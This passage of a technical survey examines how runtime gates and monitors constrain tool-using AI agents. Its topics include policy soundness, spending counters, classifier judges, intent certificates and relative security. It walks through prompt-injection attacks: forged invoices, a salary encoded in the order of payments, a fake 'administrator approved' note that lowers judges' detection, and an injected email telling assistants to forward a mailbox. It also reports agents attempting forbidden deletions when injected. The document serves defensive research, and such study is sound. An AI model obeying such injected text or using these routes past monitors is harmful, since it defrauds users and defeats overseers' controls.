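Tether's proofs start from the translated actions, so the translation of system calls stays in the trusted computing base. Testing has to find the gaps in that translation, as it did with hard links.

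EPIC28's Raucle has a Lean model that leaves out signatures, issuer pinning, expiry and revocation, so it can't show that an accepted issuer signed the grant or that the grant was in force. The model can support at most one of the theorem's three conclusions, the one about the tool and its arguments. A proof about this model couldn't have revealed the defect in Raucle's expiry check. Proofs about a model also don't establish that the running program behaves like the model.

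Raucle has a separate check that uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The aim is to show that every call that fits a tool's schema, its declared format, also meets the policy:

for every call c: schema(c) ⇒ policy(c)

A solver can prove such a statement by searching for a counterexample, a call that fits the schema but breaks the policy, and establishing that none exists. Suppose the schema for payments.transfer accepts any positive amount, and the policy sets a limit of 500 euros. The solver might return a payment of 501 euros. If the developer adds the limit to the schema, the solver might next return a payment to S-377, a recipient the policy doesn't allow. Once the schema also restricts the recipient to S-104, no counterexample exists. The proof covers every possible amount, which no set of test payments could do. If the solver stops without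 an answer, the developer should treat the check as failed.

With a schema this narrow, any call in the right format also meets the policy's conditions on amount and recipient. The gate still has to check each incoming call against the schema, because the solver's result applies only to calls that fit it. The gate also has to check everything that isn't part of the call, such as whether the grant has expired or the agent has already used it.

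## Which policies a gate can enforce

The soundness theorem covers one call at a time, so it doesn't rule out harm that builds up over several permitted calls. Suppose the accounts service gives the bookkeeping agent a reusable grant to pay S-104 up to 500 euros per transfer, and the company wants to pay this supplier at most 1,000 euros a day. If the agent makes ten transfers of 450 euros, each one meets the grant's terms. A gate with a counter allows a transfer only if

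spent today + amount ≤ 1,000

| Transfer of 450 euros | Gate without memory | Gate with a counter |
|---|---|---|
| First | allow, total 450 | allow, total 450 |
| Second | allow, total 900 | allow, total 900 |
| Third | allow, total 1,350 | deny, total stays at 900 |
| Tenth | allow, total 4,500 | deny, total stays at 900 |

The counter stays at 900 because the denied transfer never ran, so the gate would still allow a payment of 100 euros.

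### Keeping a running total

*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for access to online services, applies the same test to a daily budget. Many grants have no such counter. In *AIP*, for example, the budget field is a ceiling for one token, and the verifier doesn't add up what the agent has spent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes a general gap in which spending rules limit single transactions but not the cumulative total.

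A rule that caps a running total can fail when an agent makes calls in parallel. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls. In AWS's example, the cap is $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has finished. A rule that sums completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero at each check. A rule that sums requests instead denies the third. APEX adds up "settled or consumed" payments, so it could have the same problem if several requests arrive before it has consumed the first.

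The counter must also survive any restart the agent can trigger. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the AWS service keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session ID. A hijacked agent that can choose this ID could pay 900 euros, open a new session and pay another 900. Changing a Dogwood rule also ends the open sessions, and new sessions start with an empty history, so a routine edit at noon would reset the day's total. For a daily cap, the gate should attach the counter to the grant or the company's account.

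The policy also has to define "a day". If the counter restarts at midnight, the agent can pay 900 euros at 23:55 and 900 more at 00:05. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. Dogwood supports rolling windows, and calendar windows are still on its roadmap.

### Safety and liveness

A policy on sequences divides all possible sequences of calls into those that comply with it and those that violate it. Some of these sequences are infinite, because an agent may run indefinitely.

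A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. If a sequence x violates a safety property P, the violation shows up after some finite number of calls n, and no continuation y can repair it:

x ∉ P ⇒ ∃ n ∀ y: x₁…xₙy ∉ P

The beginning x₁…xₙ is a bad prefix. For the daily cap, a bad prefix ends with the transfer that takes the total above 1,000 euros.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite sequence u can still continue in a way that complies:

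∀ u ∃ y: uy ∈ P

"The agent eventually pays every invoice" is a liveness property. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent might still pay it tomorrow, so no finite record proves a violation.

Many everyday rules combine safety and liveness. "Pay each invoice exactly once" means paying it at most once, which is a safety property, and at least once, which is a liveness property. A gate can enforce the safety property by refusing second payments, but it can't make the agent pay.

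### Monitors that can only refuse

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proves that a monitor which watches a program's steps and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The proof uses three facts about such monitors. The monitor observes only one run of the program, so whether a run complies can't depend on other runs. It has no access to future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it can't accept a sequence that complies only if something else follows. And whenever it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

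In one of his examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

There are also safety properties that a gate cannot enforce. "The agent pays each invoice within 30 days" is a safety property because a violation is visible on day 31. A gate cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource.

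A gate can't enforce rules about information flow exactly, for a different reason. Whether a salary file influenced an email depends on what the email would have contained if the file had been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that they can check, as Tether and FORGE do by over-approximating information flow.

Schneider's monitor ends the program, whereas a gate denies one call and lets the agent continue. A gate can still enforce safety policies. For one formal logic, *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure that turns any formula in the logic's safety fragment into a monitor that suppresses single actions.

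### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress an action and insert it later. An edit automaton signals to the program that its actions have succeeded, keeps them in a buffer, and releases them once the whole group complies with the policy. Databases handle transactions similarly.

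An edit automaton can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The automaton holds each payment until the agent issues a confirmation, then releases both. If no confirmation comes, it never releases the payment.

This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite sequence satisfies a renewal property exactly when it complies at infinitely many points, so the automaton can always empty its buffer again later. Overlapping payments can prevent this. Suppose each confirmation refers to one invoice, and the agent always starts the next payment before confirming the last: pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always outstanding, so the automaton would hold every call forever. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same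 pattern for opening and closing resources. A monitor that may reorder calls could avoid the problem by releasing each payment with its confirmation.

Edit automata also need actions that they can fake. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, therefore sort actions into those a monitor can both suppress and insert, those it can only suppress or only insert, and those it can only observe. They class sending an email as an action that a monitor can suppress but not insert. A monitor can still hold back file changes, as Sistla and colleagues' Tether does.

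### Sound and transparent gates

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to agents whose calls are irreversible. In Ray's model, a gate receives the calls that have already run, the proposed call, and the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. It must immediately allow, block or replace the proposed call.

- A gate is sound if the executed sequence complies with the policy, whatever the agent proposes.
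- A gate is transparent if it executes every compliant sequence exactly as the agent proposed it, call by call.

Blocking a call can never violate a safety policy that the calls so far satisfy, because it leaves the executed sequence unchanged. A gate that denies every call is therefore sound for every safety policy that permits doing nothing. Ligatti and colleagues found exactly one computable safety property that no monitor can enforce, the one that even an empty run violates. Schneider concludes that a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, though it may forbid harmless behaviour.

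Transparency rules out a gate that denies everything, because it would also block compliant sequences. Transparency is stronger than the completeness of a single-call gate, because it requires the gate not to interfere at any point in a compliant sequence.

A gate has to check each call against the calls that ran, not those the agent proposed. Suppose the policy allows the agent to delete a ledger only after backing it up. If the gate blocks the backup but records it as done, it will then allow the deletion.

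### The characterization theorem

Ray's theorem identifies the policies for which a gate can be both sound and transparent. For a policy that at least one sequence satisfies, such a gate exists exactly when two conditions hold:

- The policy is a safety property.
- A program can decide, for every finite sequence of calls, whether it is still free of a bad prefix.

Ray's main version concerns gates whose memory consists of a few stored values and a counter for each key, such as a recipient and a day. For these gates, the second condition is that this memory is enough to recognise the good sequences.

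One direction of the proof builds a gate that runs the program from the second condition and blocks a call if and only if adding it would create a bad prefix. The gate is sound because the executed sequence never contains a bad prefix. A compliant sequence has no bad prefix, so the gate never blocks a call in it.

The other direction assumes that a sound and transparent gate exists for a policy that isn't a safety property, and derives a contradiction:

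1. Because the policy isn't a safety property, some infinite sequence x violates it without having a bad prefix. Every finite beginning of x could still turn into a compliant sequence.
2. Let the agent propose the calls of x one after another. When it proposes the n-th call, the calls so far are also the beginning of some compliant sequence z.
3. A transparent gate allows all of z, including its n-th call. The gate has the same information in both cases, so it also allows the n-th call of x.
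4. This holds for every n, so the gate executes the whole of x, which violates the policy. The gate is therefore not sound.

Ray's printed definition of soundness is too weak for the proof's last step, because it requires only that the executed sequence has no bad prefix, and x has none. Under it, a gate that allowed everything would be sound for every liveness policy. The proof works if soundness also requires each infinite executed sequence to comply with the policy, as Ligatti and colleagues' definition does.

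Ray's example is the payment rule that an edit automaton could enforce. If the agent proposes a payment and later confirms it, the sequence complies, so a transparent gate must allow the payment. But if the agent never confirms it, nobody can take the money back. A gate that blocks every payment would be sound, but it would also block payments that comply. Replacing calls or deciding at random doesn't help either.

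Real gates can hold a payment, as SoundGate does, but Ray's model leaves this out. Holding a payment helps only if the confirmation can arrive before the money is sent. If the confirmation is the supplier's receipt, it will never arrive while the gate holds the payment.

A company can often replace such a rule with a safety property. It could require confirmation before each payment, or forbid a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, so that at most one payment can remain unconfirmed. One of AWS's sample rules takes the first approach, allowing a sale of shares only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the previous hour. AWS also plans to add liveness properties to Dogwood. By Ray's theorem, blocking calls can't enforce liveness properties in general, so they would need a component that takes action itself, such as one that alerts a person.

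### The record behind the decision

The theorem assumes that the gate has correct information about what has happened. Palumbo and colleagues make this an explicit obligation for FORGE, where any fact that the rules can't derive from the record counts as false.

A sensible rule can be useless if the facts it depends on aren't recorded. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules of the form "no risky action without an earlier approval" and applied them to recorded AgentDojo runs of the older GPT-4o. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the runs without an attack. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the attack-free runs. AgentDojo doesn't record approvals, so every transfer looked unapproved, and the rules in effect flagged any call to a risky tool.

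Rules distinguished attacks from normal work better when they checked where a payee's details came from. But an attacker who planted one line in the data the agent read could defeat a simple version of this check on 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying the payee to the specific lookup that produced it, an approach similar to ToolFence's derived arguments.

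### Checking a policy in advance

An enforceable policy can still contain a mistake that makes it useless. Suppose a rule allows share sales only after an approval, but no rule allows the agent to call the approval tool. If the gate denies calls by default, the approval never happens, so the gate never allows a sale. AWS warns its users about this case. Conversely, a rule can be unable to deny anything, for example because it tests for the currency "EURO" when every call uses "EUR".

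Software cannot always find both mistakes before deployment. Ray proves that for some policy languages, no program can always determine whether a policy ever denies anything. This is true of any language whose policies can use two counters that go up, go down and can be tested for zero. Such a policy can simulate any computer program and deny a call exactly when that program halts, so a checker for these policies would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For the same reason, no program can always determine whether a policy ever allows a payment, because a policy can permit payments only after the simulated program has halted.

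The gate can easily enforce such a policy because it only has to work out the next step, but the policy is a problem for a checker that has to consider all possible futures.

Counters that only go up are much easier to analyse. For a cap of 1,000 whole euros, every total above 1,000 has the same effect, so a checker needs only 1,002 cases: the totals from 0 to 1,000, and "more than 1,000". If each recipient has a separate cap, a checker can determine whether the caps can ever cause a denial by examining just one recipient. Ray shows that answering this question takes only memory polynomial in the policy's length, though it may take a very long time. To determine whether the policy ever allows a certain payment, a checker must consider all the rules together, but the number of cases is still finite for a fixed list of recipients.

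These results favour simple budgets. A new day can start a new counter, so the old one never has to go down. If refunds restore the budget, or if one supplier's total may not exceed another's, the policy is outside the class that Ray proves decidable. So is a rolling 24-hour total, because it goes down as old payments drop out. A company that uses a rolling total prevents the midnight trick but loses the guarantee that its policy can be analysed. AWS made a similar tradeoff with Dogwood. AWS's older language, Cedar, considers each request by itself, and software can analyse Cedar policies automatically. Rules about past events lose that analysis.

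### Conditions that need a classifier

All the guarantees so far depend on the gate evaluating every condition in the policy correctly. It can correctly check whether a recipient is on a list, but checking whether an email contains personal data requires a classifier that sometimes errs.

The policies a gate can enforce depend partly on the information it has. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove that a sound guard may accept only if every situation consistent with what it observes is acceptable. For example, the number 4471-2290 in an email could be an order number, which is acceptable to send, or a patient's file number, which is not. If the gate has access only to the text, it must block both emails to be sound, but then it isn't transparent because it blocks an acceptable email. Looking the number up in a database could distinguish the two cases.

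A classifier usually gives each call a risk score, and the gate blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of violations that get through) but raises the false-block rate (the share of harmless calls that the gate refuses). Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that for any given miss rate, there is a lowest false-block rate that any rule using the same information can achieve. Getting below it at the same miss rate requires more information.

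Ray tested whether knowing the source of an instruction helps a judge, using 123 pairs of identical calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output. A judge given only the call would have to guess which one was unauthorized. When the judges were also given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized call the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the other 108.

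Small miss rates add up over many calls. If each violation has an independent chance β of getting through, the chance that at least one of H violations does is

1 − (1 − β)^H

With a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempts, this is about 64%.

A company can use known violations to set the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. This gives a statistical guarantee if future violations resemble the examples, but the resulting gate may block everything. Ray tested this method with 23 judges on 97 harmless instructions and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo. With a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked every instruction because there were too few examples. Ray used half of the attack goals to set the threshold, and even catching all of 18 examples only limits the expected miss rate to 1 in 19, or 5.3%. With a 10% target, the older model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the attack goals and blocked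 78% of the harmless instructions.

Attackers can design violations that don't resemble the examples. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In 389 paired runs, a gate with a small judge stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only when the gate was present.

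A gate can contain a classifier without weakening its other rules if the classifier can only turn an allow into a deny. The recipient list and the daily cap keep their full guarantees, and only the guarantee about personal data becomes statistical. If a missed violation would do too much harm, the company can enforce a stricter rule that needs no classifier, such as allowing email only to approved recipients. This guarantees that no personal data reaches anyone else by email, but it blocks every harmless message to an unapproved address.

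## What a sound gate does not promise

A gate can enforce its policy exactly and still allow a harmful call, because the policy may permit it. The soundness theorem establishes only that a valid grant covers each call, not that anyone should have signed the grant. A single call can therefore do harm even when all the theorem's premises hold. This problem is separate from tools that misdeclare their effects and routes around the gate, which break those premises, and from harm that builds up over several calls, which a counter can stop.

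### A grant based on a forged invoice

In call B, a doctored invoice misled the agent, and the gate stopped the payment because the grant named S-104. Now suppose a forged invoice reaches the accounts service before the service signs a grant. A thief copies a genuine invoice from S-104 for 430 euros, replaces the bank account number and sends the copy from an address that looks like the supplier's. A clerk enters the new account in the supplier register, and the accounts service signs a grant to pay 430 euros into it.

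When the agent proposes this payment, the signature, time, tool, amount and account all pass the gate's checks. The payment software then executes exactly the call the gate allowed. The theorem's conclusion holds, because a recognised issuer signed a grant that covers the call, but the thief has the money. Naming the bank account in the grant protects against later changes to the register, but this grant names the thief's account.

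Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that a robot's mission is safe or correctly written. If the software that turns a request into a signed mission picks the wrong object, the robot will fetch that object with full authorization. Their design adds a second, independent gate for physical safety, and the robot acts only if both gates allow it. A company could similarly add a fraud check, such as requiring a phone call to a number already on file before the first payment to a new account. The gate could require a record of the call, but it couldn't ensure that the caller asked the right questions.

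If Agenra's trusted directory returns two different addresses for the same recipient during a task, the monitor stops accepting either. But as Shivakumar and colleagues point out, a compromised directory can supply a wrong address while the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly.

### A missing rule

The policy can also leave out a condition nobody thought of. In one of Agenra's test tasks, an agent must send Alice the public fields of a private report, at most once. The policy marks the report confidential and allows only public data to leave by email. A trusted tool called Sanitize selects the approved fields and labels its output public. Alice's address must come from a fixed directory lookup, and the agent may use Sanitize once and send one email.

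The first version of this policy let the agent send Alice any public text, including text from an attacker, so Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the body of the email must come from Sanitize. This rule checks only the last step. If an injection makes the agent run Sanitize on the attacker's text, the output still comes from Sanitize and carries the public label. The monitor then allows the email, and Alice receives the attacker's text instead of the report. The attack also uses up the only permitted run of Sanitize, so the agent can't prepare the real summary afterwards.

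Adding a rule that the input to Sanitize must come from the tool that reads the report blocks this attack and still allows all six legitimate orders of the steps. The monitor could not have found this rule, because the policy is its only information about what the user wanted. Agenra's Lean proofs couldn't have revealed the omission either, since they show that the monitor follows whatever policy it has. To find a missing rule, someone has to think of the attack or test the policy against a separate description of the task.

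### Harmful content in a permitted message

Suppose the bookkeeping agent may answer customers' questions by replying in the same email thread, and its task tells it to use the thread as its source. A customer asks which account to pay into, but an attacker has got a message with a false account number into the thread. The agent repeats that number in its reply. The tool is permitted and the recipient is the customer who asked, so the gate allows the reply, and the customer pays the attacker.

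The checks in *APEX* are meant to stop an agent from taking an action that the task never authorized, and from basing an authorized action on information that the task gave it no reason to use. Neither check applies when the task authorizes both the action and the source. *APEX* puts such attacks outside its threat model because the gap lies in the user's own authorization, and closing it takes a content rule specific to that task.

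Such a rule is sometimes easy to write. For example, the company could require that any account number in an outgoing email be its own. A rule against misleading sentences is much harder to write.

### What the choice of calls can reveal

A secret can leak even if no message contains it. Suppose supplier S-118 has ten unpaid invoices, and the agent holds a valid grant for each. The agent has also read the payroll file while doing another task. One of the invoices contains an injected instruction to encode the director's salary in the order of the ten payments. Every payment is due and correct, so the gate allows all ten in any order. The 10! ≈ 3.6 million possible orders are enough to encode any six-digit salary, and S-118 can read the order from its bank statement.

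Noninterference is the classical property that rules this out. It requires that what an outsider observes doesn't depend on the secret. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, state a version for an agent behind a gate:

d(Out(s₀, c), Out(s₁, c)) ≤ δ for all secrets s₀ and s₁ and every context c

Out(s, c) is the probability distribution of everything the agent sends out when the secret is s and the rest of its input is c. The distance d measures how well an observer could tell two such distributions apart, and δ is a small tolerance. The salary trick violates this condition because different salaries lead to different orders.

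Li and colleagues use noninterference as a yardstick but don't claim that their own system meets it. As with other rules about information flow, evidence about a single run isn't enough to establish it. Their example is an add-on that always sends an email whose text the model writes. In one version, the add-on's instructions give the model a fixed template, and in another they tell it to copy a password into the text. Both versions have the same code, so a code review can't distinguish them. Li and colleagues prove that if the evidence looks the same for a safe version and a leaking one, a sound gate can't exempt either from runtime checks.

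PACE therefore examines each call just before execution. Among other checks, it searches the arguments for protected values in a fixed set of encodings. This misses a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. PACE also tracks how data flows into arguments, but its search for unsafe flows ignores how data influences which call the agent makes. The payments to S-118 contain no trace of the salary, so neither method would find anything.

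### Checking calls against the user's request

Some designers try to close the gap between policy and intent by deriving a narrow set of permissions from each request. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, start from the observation that a company may give an agent broad permissions for many kinds of work, while each request needs only a few. For example, an agent that is allowed to export records shouldn't export any when the user asks for a summary.

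Their gateway turns the user's message into a short-lived "intent certificate" that lists the permitted kinds of action, such as read or create, and the limits on resources and effects. Only the authenticated message, not attachments, web pages or tool results, can authorize anything. For the request "create a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50", the certificate permits one draft entry of about that amount, so a call with the amount 2,350 fails. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete one after approval, the gateway issues one certificate for the search and, once the user has picked a record, another for the deletion.

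The gateway hides the tools that the certificate doesn't cover, then checks each proposed call. A call can proceed only if

standing policy permits it ∧ certificate is valid ∧ predicted effect fits the certificate

A consistent call may still become a draft for a person to review. Because the standing policy is one of the conditions, a bad certificate can never let the agent do more than the company had already permitted. Zhu and Wang distinguish this from the stronger guarantee that the agent stays within the request, which requires assuming that the certificate permits no more than the request does and that the tool's real effect stays within the predicted one.

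In tests, the gateway's results depended heavily on the first assumption. With certificates the researchers wrote, it passed all 74 test cases, which were scripted attacks and ambiguous requests. Passing meant that it never exposed an unjustified high-risk tool or accepted an inconsistent call. It failed all 74 without certificates. Three older open-weight models then wrote certificates for 55 requests each. They correctly identified the kind of action in 73–85% of cases, but the exact resource limits in only 18–58%.

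The researchers also ran the whole system with these models, in 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests and 108 with harmless ones. The system executed no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In 24 of these, the agent had raised an amount above what the user asked for, and the other 16 involved a poisoned tool description. None of the harmless requests was completed without review. A third of them produced a draft, and most of the rest failed because the model's call was malformed. The researchers then rescored the recorded runs with stricter rules for certificates.

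| Certificates | Unsafe drafts accepted, of 198 | Useful drafts, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| As the models wrote them | 40 | 36 |
| With strict checks on their limits | 15 | 15 |
| With strict checks and limits in a standard form | 0 | 15 |

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhu and Wang wrote the stricter rules after studying the failures. The certificates also don't fully explain the absence of unsafe executions, because the underlying gateway already turns risky changes into drafts and executed nothing unsafe in the scripted tests even without certificates. Newer models would probably extract limits more accurately, but a misread limit would still pass every later check.

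### The case against "verified intent"

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that no system can verify intent, however good its model, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe what the user had in mind. They distinguish whether a payment is what the user wanted from whether it stays under its limit, which has a definite answer that anyone can confirm afterwards. The word "verified" tends to blur the two questions. Feedback doesn't settle what the user wanted, since a user who accepts a result may only be tolerating it.

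One recommendation is that systems report both whether each action passes the rules and a separate, explicitly uncertain estimate of how well it matches the user's intent. The more irreversible the action, the higher the estimate should be before the action is allowed. But choosing that threshold raises the same problem, because developers can tune it only against feedback and acceptance rates. A very high threshold also leads users back to approving requests without reading them.

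Their main example of misleading language is Verifiable Intent, a 2026 standard from Mastercard and Google that ties agents' purchases to a person's authorization. They consider its cryptography sound. The standard binds the amount, the merchant and the time, and carries the user's open-ended instructions without claiming to enforce them. They object to the name because it could lead auditors and users to think the standard also guarantees that a purchase matches what the buyer wanted.

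The two positions are closer than their names suggest, because Zhu and Wang describe a certificate as a limited reading of the request, not as proof of the user's mental state. But their stronger guarantee depends on comparing the certificate with an independent, correct statement of what the request permits. The researchers wrote that statement themselves for their tests. If Bhatia and Neuman are right, no definitive statement of this kind exists in real use. How much this matters depends on the request. "Pay S-104 430 euros for invoice 2291" leaves little to interpret, and the user can confirm each field. For "sort out the supplier's complaint", two careful people might write quite different certificates, and the gate can only enforce the one it receives.

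Bhatia and Neuman also describe a correct denial that harms the user. An agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, which the user loses if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands biometric identification and the user's full bank history. A monitor stops the process, as its rules require, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to hand over the data. Bhatia and Neuman propose that a grant should carry instructions for undoing its effects, such as cancelling a pending charge. Nothing can undo the loss of the deposit, so in such cases the system should ask the user before it aborts.

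### Faithfulness as an assumption

*APEX* makes a stronger claim than the soundness theorem, namely that the user's task authorizes every effect the gate allows. To get there, it assumes that its written record of the task is right. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, a model compiles the request into a contract. For "pay the invoice in the latest email from S-104", the contract might contain three steps:

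- Acquire the latest email from S-104.
- Derive the amount and the account from the invoice in it.
- Pay that amount into that account.

As with ToolFence's derived arguments, the contract specifies where each value must come from but not what it must be. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate tries to reconstruct every argument from its permitted source, using its records of what each tool returned. If it can't, it denies the payment.

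The proof rests on three explicit assumptions:

- **Contract fidelity.** The task authorizes every effect that the contract permits, including any limit on repeated actions.
- **Correct receipts.** The records show what the tools really returned, and the checking scripts work correctly.
- **Valid interpretation.** Where several values could fit a step, a model picks one that fits the contract's description.

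If the gate allows a payment, the second and third assumptions imply that the contract permits it, and the first then implies that the task authorizes it. By induction, the same holds for every effect in the run, provided they all pass through the gate and the contract never changes.

The first assumption is that the written rules match the user's wishes, which no program can guarantee. The contract is written before the agent reads anything untrusted, so any error in it comes from misreading the request. Setting the contract in advance also limits which tasks *APEX* can handle. A request such as "execute the TODOs in this email" depends on the email's contents, so no contract written beforehand can express it fully.

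None of the three assumptions requires a receipt's content to be true, so a forged email from S-104 would still get the thief paid.

### Comparing an attacked agent with a reference agent

Two papers from November 2026 take another approach, which needs neither a statement of intent nor a separate policy for each task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) begins with a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's free times. The owner wants its replies to depend on private data, but that dependence violates noninterference. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, which is fixed before they read anything untrusted. The reference agent's model reads untrusted text as data but never follows instructions in it.

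An agent is relatively secure if an injection lets an attacker learn only what the reference agent could also reveal. In simplified form, for any two secrets s₁ and s₂ and any attacker input a,

agent(s₁, a) ≠ agent(s₂, a) ⇒ ∃ a′: reference(s₁, a′) ≠ reference(s₂, a′)

Here agent(s, a) and reference(s, a) stand for what the attacker observes. The assistant passes if it follows an injected instruction to "send your calendar", because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same free times. But it fails if an injection makes it add a password reset code, because no email makes the reference agent send one.

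The definition also exposes leaks that a check on single calls misses. Suppose Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and the monitor allows one message with that text. An injection tells the agent to send a secret before it sends the reply. If the secret differs from the approved text, the monitor denies the injected call and the reply goes out as planned. If they match, the monitor allows the injected call, and the same text goes out one step early. In both cases the monitor permits one approved message, but an attacker who can see when it is sent learns whether the secret equals the reply, which the reference agent never reveals.

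Dongol proves that one simple monitor policy is enough for relative security against attackers who see only the content and order of messages. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof holds for any model, as long as each injection triggers a single call and the secrets don't affect when the model follows it. Under this policy, an agent can't answer an email after reading it if sending is one of the withdrawn tools. Even a monitor that denies every call satisfies relative security, which doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent has the same monitor.

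Relative security concerns leaks, and *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) adds a counterpart for actions, called relative integrity. It applies to the ordered sequence of the user's trusted inputs and the agent's effects. If untrusted content can change this sequence, the reference agent must be able to produce the changed sequence from some untrusted content of its own. Dongol's example is an agent that has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email and obeys whatever the invoice says.

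| Instruction in the invoice | What the agent does | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pays Bob | Holds |
| Change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Holds, because an invoice with Mallory in the payee field has the same result |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | Makes two payments | Fails, because the reference agent never pays twice |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | Fails, because the reference agent never deletes anything |

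The second row is the forged invoice again. The definition doesn't count the payment against the agent, because the reference agent would make it too. The weakness is in the plan, which takes the payee from the invoice, so the fix is to change the plan.

The third row shows what relative integrity adds to soundness for single calls. If the company had signed a reusable grant that covered both payments, the gate would correctly allow each one, and the soundness theorem would hold. Relative integrity would still fail, because the task required only one payment. Relative integrity also depends on the order of calls. If an injection delays a payment until after the user has typed "cancel", the payment may still have a valid grant, but a reference agent that honours the cancellation can't produce that sequence.

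An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If an injection makes the calendar assistant send the same reply twice, the attacker learns nothing new, but the assistant has taken an action nobody asked for. Conversely, in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email made the assistant put private data into an image's web address. The assistant shows such images anyway, so relative integrity holds in Dongol's model, but the data leaks.

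A system can pass both tests and still allow an attack, because each test may rely on a different run of the reference system. Dongol's example comes from Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs in protected areas of a processor. An attacker simulates a confidential transfer without committing it and learns whether the sender's balance covers the secret amount. The reference system reveals this only when it commits the transfer, and has no effect only when it doesn't. Relative robustness, the strictest of the three properties, therefore requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects.

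Because these properties also compare several runs, Dongol uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute them in advance for models of particular agents. The method also requires the agent to have a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the agent chooses each call as it goes, as many current agents do, there is no reference agent to compare it with. The method also misses faults in the plan itself. For example, an agent that pays both Bob and Mallory whatever the invoice says has relative integrity, because the attacker's text doesn't change what the agent does.

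## How gates perform in tests

A proof can establish that a gate enforces its policy, but testing is needed to measure how often models propose forbidden calls and how much useful work the gate prevents. Published results are easy to misread because "success" can refer to any of four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Bookkeeping example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Forbidden calls that the model proposes | The agent requests a payment to S-377 |
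| Executions | Forbidden calls that run | The bank receives that payment |
| False refusals | Legitimate calls that the gate denies | The gate blocks the genuine payment to S-104 |
| Completion | Tasks that the agent finishes | S-104 gets its 430 euros |

A gate can block every unauthorized call even when the model keeps making them. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, ran 150 trials in which a record contained an instruction to delete files but the agent had no token for deletion. The models tried to delete files 123 times, in 105 of the trials, and no deletion ran. Each attempt would have done harm if the gate had been missing or faulty.

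Agents can also fail to complete tasks for reasons other than the monitor's refusals. In one test of ToolFence by Li and colleagues, the monitor accepted all 227 legitimate calls, yet the small model Qwen3-8B completed only 40% of its banking tasks without an attack. It completed 42% under the loosest rules, so the model itself caused most of the failures. In another of Leong's tests, agents carried out authorized deletions in only 120 of 150 trials, mainly because a limit of 500 tokens per output cut off many of Claude Sonnet 5's calls. With a higher limit, the agents succeeded in 144.

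### AgentDojo

Many developers of gates use *AgentDojo*, a benchmark for prompt injection. Its original version has 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security tests. According to Invariant Labs, it groups them into suites for office work, Slack, banking and travel, each with its own tools, user tasks and attack goals. A security test pairs a user task with an attack goal and hides the attacker's instruction in data that a tool returns. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the email tells AI assistants to forward the whole mailbox. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

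The US AI Safety Institute later extended the benchmark in a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*. Version 1.2.2 has 949 attacked runs.

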